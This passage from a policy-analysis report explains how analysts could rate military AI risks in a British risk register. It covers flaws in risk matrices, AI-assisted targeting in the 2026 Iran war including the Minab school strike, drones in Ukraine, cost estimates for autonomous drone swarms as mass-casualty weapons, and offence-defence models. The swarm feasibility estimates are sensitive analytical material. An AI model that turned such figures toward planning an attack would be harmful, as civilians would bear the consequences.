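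The error can also be systematic. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's article, notes that the results are worst when probability falls as impact rises. Suppose the probability and impact of every risk on a list add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.40 and an impact of 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14 and lands in the bottom cell. One with a probability of 0.05 and an impact of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.035 but lands in a higher cell. On this list, every risk in the bottom cell has a larger expected loss than every risk in the cells above it, so a random ranking would be better than the matrix. Military AI risks probably follow this pattern to some extent, with many small failures and a few possible disasters.

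Cox made three other criticisms, which Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, sets out in his reply:

- **Resolution:** A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give identical ratings to risks of very different size.
- **Resources:** The categories are a poor basis for dividing up money. For example, they do not show what it would cost to reduce each risk.
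- **Subjectivity:** When the consequences of an event are uncertain, there is no objective way to assign them to one category.

The last criticism applies to the stray reconnaissance drone in UNIDIR's scenario. Such a flight would nearly always lead to a diplomatic protest or to nothing, but very rarely it might start a war. Analysts could therefore rate its impact as minor or catastrophic, and either rating would be right in some cases. The register's fixed scenario largely solves this problem, as long as the likelihood refers to the same scenario. An analyst who combines the impact of a war with the likelihood of a stray drone greatly exaggerates the risk.

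Cox also argued that a minimally reliable matrix must meet a condition he called weak consistency, under which every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one. The lowest likelihood band starts at zero, so each of its cells includes risks with an expected loss close to zero. None of those cells can therefore be red, even if the impact is nuclear war. A government that wants to give special attention to very unlikely catastrophes will have to do so outside the colour scheme.

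*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which the scales of a US military safety standard rank two fuel-leakage hazards in the wrong order. Such reversals therefore occur in matrices that organisations use, as well as in invented ones.

### The defence, and what experiments found

Talbot accepts that matrices can mislead, especially when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He points out that Cox advised caution and "careful explanations of embedded judgments" rather than abolishing matrices, and he agrees with that advice. He adds that the only table defining consequences in Cox's article is a poor example of its kind.

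Organisations that use matrices also tend to make modest claims for them. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now. It also says each axis must cover the full range of outcomes people consider possible.

Better definitions answer the complaint about subjectivity, but they cannot prevent reversals, which occur whenever someone cuts a continuous scale into bands. How much the reversals matter depends on the bands. In the register, each band for likelihood and for deaths is about five times the one before. If officials rank cells by adding the two scores, a risk in a lower-ranked cell can be up to about five times larger than one in a higher-ranked cell. That may be tolerable for emergency planning, but the limit does not hold in the open-ended bands at the extremes, where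 the worst effects of military AI fall. For example, the top impact band includes both an accident that kills 1,001 people and a nuclear war that kills millions.

Until recently, there was little experimental evidence on whether people understand risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested designs modelled on the British register in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the public. Participants compared hypothetical flood risks in 18 questions. In the first experiment, people who used a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 right, and people who read a short paragraph of text instead got 7.2. The difference was not statistically significant.

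In the second experiment, some participants saw the usual score labels of 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show that each band is five times the last. The second group averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for the first. The second group still did better when the researchers removed questions that people could answer by reading the labels.

The usual labels can mislead. For example, a 2% chance of 90 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths both give about two expected deaths. On the register's scale, the first risk scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and the second scores 1 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives 9 and 5, which makes the first risk look almost twice as large. With the new labels, the products are 25 × 25 and 1 × 625, which both equal 625.

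The participants were ordinary adults looking at one or two risks at a time, so the scores may not apply to defence officials with a full matrix. But technical skill may not protect much against bias. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge University group that ran the experiments, also found that colours biased people towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. A review of 30 oil-industry papers, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, lists known faults of matrices in professional use, including range compression and "centering bias", a tendency to choose the middle categories.

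### The scale for the British example

The analysts keep RAND Europe's three words for impact but define them by the size of the harm as well as the type of conflict. They rate national and international impact separately, because a scenario can be much worse for relations between states than for Britain.

| Level | National impact on the UK | International impact |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Britain loses ground to a rival or suffers damage it can repair within a few years | Relations or rules worsen, but without a major war |
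| Severe | Britain or NATO could lose a conventional war, or Britain suffers comparable harm in peacetime | A major conventional war starts, spreads or lasts much longer |
| Catastrophic | Mass deaths in Britain, or the loss of its ability to govern or defend itself | Nuclear war, or another disaster of similar size |

Each row has one scenario for a loss and, where there is a gain, another for the gain. A gain has the same impact level as the harm it would help to avoid. For example, better early warning that prevented a nuclear launch would be a gain at the catastrophic level.

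Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens by the end of 2031 and that military AI makes a real difference to it. Without the second condition, the analysts would be rating the general danger of war with Russia. They use the expressions in the Probability Yardstick, which divides the middle of the range much more finely than the register, where everything above 25% is in one band. But the Yardstick has only one expression for everything up to 5%, and for a catastrophe the difference between 4% and 0.1% matters. The analysts therefore divide that lowest range at the register's limits of 1% and 0.2%.

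Sometimes analysts know too little to justify even a broad band. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite a recommendation to develop scenarios when analysts know little or nothing about an event's likelihood or impact. In the row for such an event, the analysts keep the scenario, give a range that covers several bands, or write "unknown".

Each confidence rating is high, moderate or low, and is followed by a sentence on the main weakness in the evidence. The matrix has no colours and no combined score.

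A row for information manipulation might describe a scenario in which forged recordings spread during a dispute with Russia and turn enough voters against a NATO deployment that Britain delays it by several weeks. The national and international impacts are both rated "significant" rather than higher because the troops can still go later. The likelihood is "unlikely", or 25–35%, because forgeries are easy to make but one would have to change a decision that many other things also influence. Confidence is low because it is much easier to count forgeries than to show that one of them changed a government's decision. A documented case would raise confidence.

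## Rating changes in military mass and lethality

RAND Europe's list puts mass (the quantity of forces and weapons) and lethality (how effectively they destroy what they attack) in one row. The shorthand "mass lethality" is misleading because it also suggests mass-casualty potential, the ability to kill on a very large scale. Software that lets an army hit twice as many tanks increases its mass and lethality without necessarily bringing it any closer to a weapon that could kill 100,000 people in one city.

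The analysts in London therefore rate mass and lethality separately from mass-casualty potential. They can draw on the wars in Iran and Ukraine for the first rating, but have to rely mainly on calculation for the second, because nobody has carried out a mass-casualty attack with autonomous weapons.

### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it the "kill chain". AI shortens some of its steps much more than others. A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the data company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the platform to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that after a strike, the software reviews damage reports and produces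 a new target list within minutes.

| Step | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Analysts watch drone video and study satellite images | Computer vision draws a box around likely targets, and an analyst checks them |
| Combine | Staff collect data from separate systems, sometimes as printouts | One map brings together video, radar, intercepted signals and documents |
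| Choose a weapon | Staff move details by hand between eight or nine systems | An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel |
| Approve | A commander decides | A commander still decides, but may have more cases and less time for each |
| Strike | An aircraft or missile travels to the target | Little changes, unless the weapon guides itself |
| Assess | Analysts compare images from before and after | Software reviews the damage reports and proposes new targets |

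Military AI saves time mostly before anyone approves a strike. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Even if software did all the gathering, it would not shorten a cruise missile's flight.

CSIS also quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Language models, which let users question the system in ordinary English, may have added to this gain since then. An anonymous official estimated that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

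### The 2026 campaign in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. CSIS doesn't explain how it arrived at "ten times". Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

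*Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, compared the campaign's opening days with earlier campaigns. The table uses Airwars' figures except in the last row, which uses the White House count.

| Campaign | Declared targets | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | Just over 3,000 | First six months | About 17 |
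| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | First 23 days | About 480 |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2024 | 1,600 | First day | 1,600 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | More than 1,000 | 52 days | About 20 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026 | About 4,000 | First 100 hours | About 1,000 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | More than 13,000 | 38 days | About 340 |

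The combined figure for the first 100 hours is an estimate, because Israel published only partial counts. Some armed forces also choose to publish the number of targets, and others the number of strikes or bombs. There is no fixed ratio between these counts, because one strike may use several bombs and one target may need several strikes.

### Separating AI's share from other causes

The number of targets a force can hit each day depends on whichever resource runs short. Suppose its staff can prepare 100 targets a day, and its aircraft and missiles can hit 400. If AI lets the staff prepare 1,000, the force can hit 400 a day, a fourfold increase, although its staff work ten times faster. To hit more, it needs more aircraft or munitions.

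If planners start a war with several thousand targets already on file from peacetime, how fast they can prepare targets hardly matters in the first few days. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that US officials had developed potential targets in Iran over several years, and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. AI may have helped to find some of those, but the planners also had months or years of ordinary intelligence work to use.

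AI should therefore make more difference later in a campaign, when the prepared target list runs low and the enemy has moved what it can, so a sustained rate is better evidence of AI's contribution than the first day's rate. Israel's rate in Lebanon fell from 1,600 targets on the first day to 280 later the same week. The American rate in Iran also fell, but after three weeks it was still between 300 and 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*. Airwars cites an Israeli magazine's report that before October 2023, a rate of 100 to 200 targets a day left the Israeli air force with no targets of military value. An AI system called Habsora ("the Gospel") then allowed it to identify targets much faster over a long period.

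Another check is to compare campaigns that used the same software. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had Maven in 2024 and presumably still had it in 2025, when it hit about 20 targets a day in Yemen. Most of the difference between the Yemen and Iran campaigns must therefore come from the size of the force, the number of known targets and the political decision to fight a bigger war.

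In the army exercises, performance stayed about the same while the number of staff fell by 99%. The exercises are the best public evidence that AI saves labour, but like other trials, they are weaker evidence about war.

A gain in accuracy may also have nothing to do with AI. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute this to better satellite navigation. An analyst who credited AI with every recent improvement in weapons would overrate its effect.

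For Iran, the analysts could reasonably conclude that AI greatly reduced the staff time needed for each target. It probably also let US forces keep up a high targeting rate for longer. No public source shows how many of the 13,000 targets US forces would have missed without it.

### The Minab school and civilian harm

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a US military finding that an American "targeting error" had caused the strike. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the mission's report and has not directly accepted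 responsibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The original mistake was in the data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that some intelligence analysts had noticed that the site had changed. Satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground, but nobody updated the main database used for targeting. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* (The Business Standard) reports that the school also had its own website.

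Accounts of AI's part have changed over time. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg's later sources, who were involved in the internal review, gave it a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what they said:

- Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day.
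- Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.
- The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and changes in their role.

Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so this account depends on anonymous officials.

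The two accounts are compatible. People failed to correct a record, software passed it on quickly, and other people failed to catch the mistake. It is still unclear whether staff would have caught it in a slower process. They would have had more time for each site, but they might have trusted the database anyway.

Maven's own errors are a separate problem. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Pentagon data from 2024 suggesting that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather. The system has improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy today, but a tenfold gain in speed is still worth less if people have to correct many of the results.

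A more accurate system can still increase total harm. Suppose that 2% of an air force's strikes hit the wrong place, and AI cuts this to 1% while allowing four times as many strikes. The number of wrong strikes would double. An assessment therefore needs both the error rate and the total number of errors.

There is little historical evidence on how military AI affects civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and finds no evidence that they reduced civilian harm. The number of Maven-assisted US strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified, so comparing civilian deaths before and after Maven's arrival cannot isolate its effect there. Detecting a vehicle is also easier than identifying the people inside it. Shabibi describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human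 observers had missed. US forces attacked it and killed two men. Their surviving companion said they were farm workers, but the military rejected his claim.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and began to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software that compared each old record with recent images and public websites might have flagged the school. Whether AI reduces civilian harm depends partly on if commanders use the time it saves for checks like this or for more strikes.

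### Drones in Ukraine

Drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95%. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026, with nearly 30,000 soldiers killed or wounded. Both figures include drones that a pilot steers throughout the flight, so they measure the effect of cheap drones and set only an upper limit on the effect of AI-guided ones.

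AI contributes in at least two ways. First, it searches for targets. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Second, it guides drones, which makes them less vulnerable to jamming.

Weapon guidance has advanced quickly. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. Russia has also sent jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective. Analysts think it does this to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

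A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone's outlet said a person makes the final decision to strike.

The evidence from Ukraine suggests that cheap drones have greatly increased military mass and that AI's contribution is growing but unmeasured. To measure it, analysts would need the hit rates of AI-guided and hand-flown drones against similar targets under similar jamming. Both armies probably have this data and have good reasons to keep it secret.

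### Why targets struck are a poor measure of success

By StrategyPage's count, Ukrainian drones hit about 6,700 targets a day in June 2026, roughly twenty times the American average in Iran. This ratio does not measure the relative effectiveness of the two campaigns, because a soldier on a motorcycle and the headquarters of an air force each count as one target.

The count also leaves out how the opponent responds. Disabling a radar that its crew repairs within two days helps the attacker much less than disabling it for the rest of the war, and if the attacker has to hit it again, the count may go up. AI can make the count more misleading, because when software produces targets faster than commanders use up their munitions, they can fill each day's list with less valuable sites.

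Most importantly, hitting targets does not guarantee that a government achieves its political aim. The US campaign in Yemen hit over 1,000 targets, but we cannot tell from that number alone whether the Houthis could still threaten shipping afterwards. At the strategic level, the analysts would rather know how long the damage lasted, what it cost, and whether the opponent changed its behaviour.

This assessment should also include civilian deaths, which matter in their own right and can make a war harder to win by reducing a government's support at home and among its allies. At least 258 civilians died in the Yemen campaign, by Airwars' count, or about one for every four declared targets. On the first day in Lebanon, at least 271 died, or about one for every six. The Yemen campaign was much slower but killed more civilians per target. Airwars warns that population density, rules of engagement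 and the quality of intelligence all affect the toll, so the number of targets is not a reliable guide to it.

### Autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction

Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that swarms of small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, made this fear famous with its 2017 "Slaughterbots" campaign. The argument is mainly about labour. An attack by 100,000 drones needs a huge organisation if every drone needs a pilot, but if the drones find and attack people by themselves, the attacker needs only enough drones and a way to deliver them. Drones also require no plutonium or nerve agent, whose supply governments control.

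Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, examined whether such weapons could kill at least a million people across several regions. They judged this unlikely in the near future but thought mass-casualty attacks on cities could become possible.

Anthony Aguirre estimated the cost of inflicting 100,000 casualties with drones. He assumed that each drone costs $100 and that half of them succeed, so the attacker needs 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million. Doubling this to pay for delivery gives $40 million. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the second and third rows below use less favourable ones, chosen for illustration.

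| Price per drone | Share that succeed | Drones needed | Total cost, including delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $500 | 10% | 1 million | $1 billion |
| $1,000 | 2% | 5 million | $10 billion |

For comparison, Maas and his co-authors cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. Under Aguirre's assumptions a swarm costs about the same, and under the others it costs far more. But a government or group that cannot obtain a warhead at any price might still be able to buy drones.

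The objection that there are too few drones for a very large attack was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Maas and his co-authors relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade, which the war in Ukraine has made obsolete. They also noted that companies sold around five million consumer drones in 2020, so civilian factories could in principle supply enough for such an attack.

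Delivery remains difficult. Small drones cannot fly far or carry much. If each weighed one kilogram, 200,000 of them would weigh 200 tonnes, or about ten heavy lorry loads before packaging and launchers. A state could move that much, but it would have to bring the lorries close to the city without anyone noticing. A terrorist group would also have to buy, arm and test the drones in secret, and Maas and his colleagues doubt that one could prepare so large an attack undetected. Larger drones can fly from much further away, but in smaller numbers. Even with a wartime industry, Ukraine was launching just over 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and wanted to reach 1,000, according to Kryzhanivska.

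Countermeasures reduce the danger but don't remove it. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine shoots down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, and Russia plans to spend $12 billion on more drones. Most cities have no such defences, and jamming would do little against drones that need no radio link. But people can go indoors, and a charge small enough for a tiny drone is much less dangerous to someone behind a wall. The first minutes of an attack would therefore probably be the deadliest.

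The drone war in Ukraine is a rough comparison. StrategyPage's figures imply about one soldier killed or wounded for every seven targets hit, and it took a month to reach 30,000 casualties. Soldiers are more spread out and better protected than a crowd in a city, so an attack on civilians could be much deadlier. Still, no day of the war has come close to 100,000 deaths.

Maas and his co-authors quote the drone expert Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks swarms could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most larger nuclear weapons. A state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little from building such a swarm for mass killing. Drones could also spread a chemical or biological agent, but then the agent would provide most of the killing power, and the attack might not need autonomy. The analysts would count that danger under the empowerment of non-state actors.

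On balance, an autonomous attack that kills thousands of people in a city is technically plausible for a capable state by 2031. Drones alone could not realistically cause a worldwide catastrophe by then unless they become far cheaper and defences fail to improve.

### The ratings for the British example

The analysts can now record one gain and one loss in the row for mass and lethality, and add a separate row for mass-casualty potential.

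| Scenario | National impact | International impact | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mass and lethality, gain:** NATO becomes able to hit twice as many Russian military targets in the first week of a war as in 2026, and could not do so without AI | Severe | Severe | Likely (55–75%) | Moderate |
| **Mass and lethality, loss:** Russia can launch so many self-guiding drones that NATO planners no longer expect to hold the Baltic states | Severe | Severe | Unlikely (25–35%) | Low |
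| **Mass-casualty potential, loss:** An attacker kills more than 10,000 people in a British city within a day, using autonomous drones | Catastrophic | Severe | Remote chance (under 1%) | Moderate |

The gain is rated "severe" because it would help Britain and its allies avoid losing a conventional war. It is rated likely because NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025 and the savings in staff time are large. Confidence is only moderate because the alliance would also need enough munitions to hit the extra targets, and Russia would try to deceive the software.

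Britain would also depend on an American supplier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose language model Maven used, shows how awkward this can be. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch on other models in its classified systems. The analysts should record both this weakness and the risk of a British strike like the one in Minab alongside the gain.

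The loss to Russia is less likely because NATO can learn from Ukraine's defences and has far more money to spend. Confidence is low because the figures from Ukraine do not separate AI-guided drones from the rest. The gain and the loss could both happen, so their likelihoods do not have to add up to 100%.

The attack on a British city is a remote chance because the states most capable of it would risk nuclear retaliation, and terrorist groups would struggle to prepare it in secret. The range covers the two lowest bands because the evidence is too limited to distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%. The estimate's main weakness is uncertainty about how well an attacker could hide the preparations. A foiled plot involving thousands of autonomous drones would justify raising the likelihood at once.

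## Rating the balance between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and analysts usually express it as a ratio of costs. The ratings for mass and lethality show only how much force each side could use by 2031, not whether the extra force would do more to help Russia take a Baltic town or to help NATO keep it. If AI made both sides twice as strong, the Baltic states might be safer or in more danger, depending on whether attacking or defending became easier.

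*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. If a state must spend $3 million on an offensive to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio favours the defender. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) uses a similar definition, comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

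Garfinkel and Dafoe found two hidden assumptions in Lynn-Jones's version. The first is that the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that if $3 million defeats $1 million, $6 million defeats $2 million. The second is that an attack is certain either to succeed or to fail, which is a poor description of, say, a cyberattack that blacks out part of a city. They therefore suggest measuring either the spending ratio needed to achieve a given result or how well an attacker could expect to do at a given ratio. Both can change as spending grows.

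### Jervis's argument

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why the balance matters to war and peace. In a "security dilemma", the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

A hypothetical example shows how this balance affects arms races. Suppose NATO and Russia can each offset a dollar of the other's attacking forces by spending 50 cents on defence. If Russia spends $10 billion on attacking forces, NATO responds with $5 billion. If that worries Russia, it needs to spend only another $2.5 billion to feel as safe as before. The responses keep shrinking, and the two sides' combined spending never exceeds $20 billion. If it instead takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, NATO responds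 with $15 billion and Russia with $22.5 billion, and each response is larger than the last.

Jervis also thought that leaders who believe attack has the advantage expect wars to be short and profitable. They keep large forces ready, recruit allies early and are quick to see an ambiguous move as hostile. He treated the incentive to strike first as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann separate it from the balance. The British matrix covers it under escalation.

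*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which a shift towards attack is not always bad. Two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need expensive forces to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A short war could still leave Estonia occupied before help arrived. Even so, the model is a reason to record both where the balance stands and which way it is moving.

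### Mission, terrain and date

A common objection to rating this balance is that few weapons are purely offensive or defensive. A tank can lead an invasion or a counter-attack against one. An anti-aircraft missile seems defensive, but it can also protect an advancing army. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is a meaningful balance of technological, geographical and human factors at all. Glaser and Kaufmann respond to the related criticisms that scholars have no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody can measure it.

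The balance between attack and defence is best understood as a property of a situation rather than of a weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe define it for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Terrain also matters, since rivers and mountains slow attackers and expose troops as they cross. There is therefore no general answer to whether drones favour attack. The analysts in London can instead ask what losses and expense Russia would face in seizing a particular Baltic town in 2031 and holding it for a month against NATO forces already in place.

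The date of an assessment matters because first impressions of a new weapon are often wrong. Early analyses of the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 suggested that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defence, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a $500,000 tank. Further study cast doubt on this, and Jervis, writing five years after the war, declined to make a firm judgement. Analysts who draw conclusions from drones in Ukraine are also relying on early evidence.

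### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides increase their investment together, and argue that this growth can favour attack at first and defence later. The question is useful for AI because AI in effect gives each side more weapons and more people looking for software flaws.

Their model of an invasion shows why. In the version below, a front has ten sectors, each of which can hold at most 10,000 soldiers per side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker fills as many sectors as it can and loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome.

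| Size of each army | Defenders per sector | Sectors attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row. Small armies leave gaps, and the attacker exploits them by concentrating its troops. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front, the attacker can't gain much by concentrating, because only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place.

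Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical examples fit this pattern. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went round it in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap. In 1944, Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops among many possible landing places. A much larger German army could have defended all of them, even against a larger invasion. But if both armies had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims.

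The model leaves out reinforcements, treats every sector as identical and assumes that the defender can't see the attack coming. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to such assumptions leave the basic mechanism intact. The table also depends on both sides growing together. If the attacker has 40,000 soldiers and the defender still has 10,000, then 32,000 break through. A lead in adopting AI could therefore matter more than AI's general effect.

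Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. Based on the model, large numbers of cheap drones could eventually help NATO on the Baltic front by covering every sector, but the years before then might be more dangerous.

### RAND's four competitions

In January 2026, Heitzenrater and colleagues at RAND divided warfare into four "building block" competitions and asked how each would change if AI made thinking power plentiful. They call their assessment preliminary, and it relies more on simple models and historical comparisons than on data from current wars. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their findings in detail.

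**Quantity against quality.** The RAND team expects AI to favour quantity. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years, like a missile. The team estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie.

The team doubts that AI will make the battlefield transparent, even though it can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any human analyst. A force could also use AI to hide, by running decoys, generating fake radio traffic and moving its troops when no satellite is overhead. An earlier account of such "fog of war machines" in War on the Rocks described how a force could also add signs of forgery to its genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy can't learn what genuine traffic looks like.

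The RAND team supports this with a mathematical argument that is weaker than it sounds. Combining data from many sensors is an "NP-hard" problem, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But delivery companies face NP-hard problems every day when they plan routes, and they find answers that are good enough. A more convincing point is that no computer can analyse information its sensors never collected.

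**Centralised against decentralised command.** The team thinks armed forces will keep "mission command", in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't. It doesn't expect AI to lead to a single headquarters directing everything, or to swarms of drones making all their own decisions.

**Cyber offence against cyber defence.** Attackers have the advantage today because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. The team thinks AI could reduce that advantage by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. But AI tools are also new targets for attackers, and an intruder who takes over an AI security monitor may gain access to the whole network.

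The team advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Only the cyber competition is directly about attack and defence. Either side can use cheap drones or decoys, so the analysts have to work out which side they help in each mission. Good sensors would probably help NATO in the Baltic by showing where Russian troops were gathering. Good decoys would help Russia regain the surprise that the attacker in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depends on, although NATO could also use them to protect its guns and headquarters.

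### Lanchester's square law

The argument for quantity relies on equations that date from the First World War. Lanchester's square law applies to battles in which everyone can aim at any opponent. It measures a force's fighting strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

strength = quality × number²

Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side that doubles the quality of its aircraft can therefore match an opponent that has only about 1.4 times as many, because 1.4 is roughly the square root of two. For example, 100 aircraft of double quality have a strength of 2 × 100², or 20,000, and 141 ordinary ones have almost the same strength.

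The RAND team uses the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, as its historical case. The Me 262 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, but by this law the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to match it. The team suggests that nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

ScienceBlog describes a modern version, in which 300 excellent aircraft with the same ninefold advantage meet 950 cheaper drones:

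- **The 300 aircraft:** 9 × 300² = 810,000
- **The 950 drones:** 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. If each of the better aircraft cost 4.7 times as much as a drone, the drone force would also cost about a third less.

This result depends on all 950 drones fighting at once. If they arrived in three equal waves, the 300 aircraft would win under the same equations, with about 238 left. Range, bases, fuel and radio links would affect how many drones could reach the battle together. The better aircraft might also fire from beyond the drones' range, which would violate the law's assumptions. The calculation is therefore a good reason to take large numbers of cheap drones seriously, but it can't predict the outcome of a real battle.

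The square law can also be applied to ground defence. By an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers at the point of attack. Under the law, this means that cover and preparation make each defender about nine times as effective as an attacker. If AI-guided drones could find and hit defenders under cover, and this cut their advantage from nine times to four, the attacker would need only twice the defender's numbers.

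### Evidence from Ukraine

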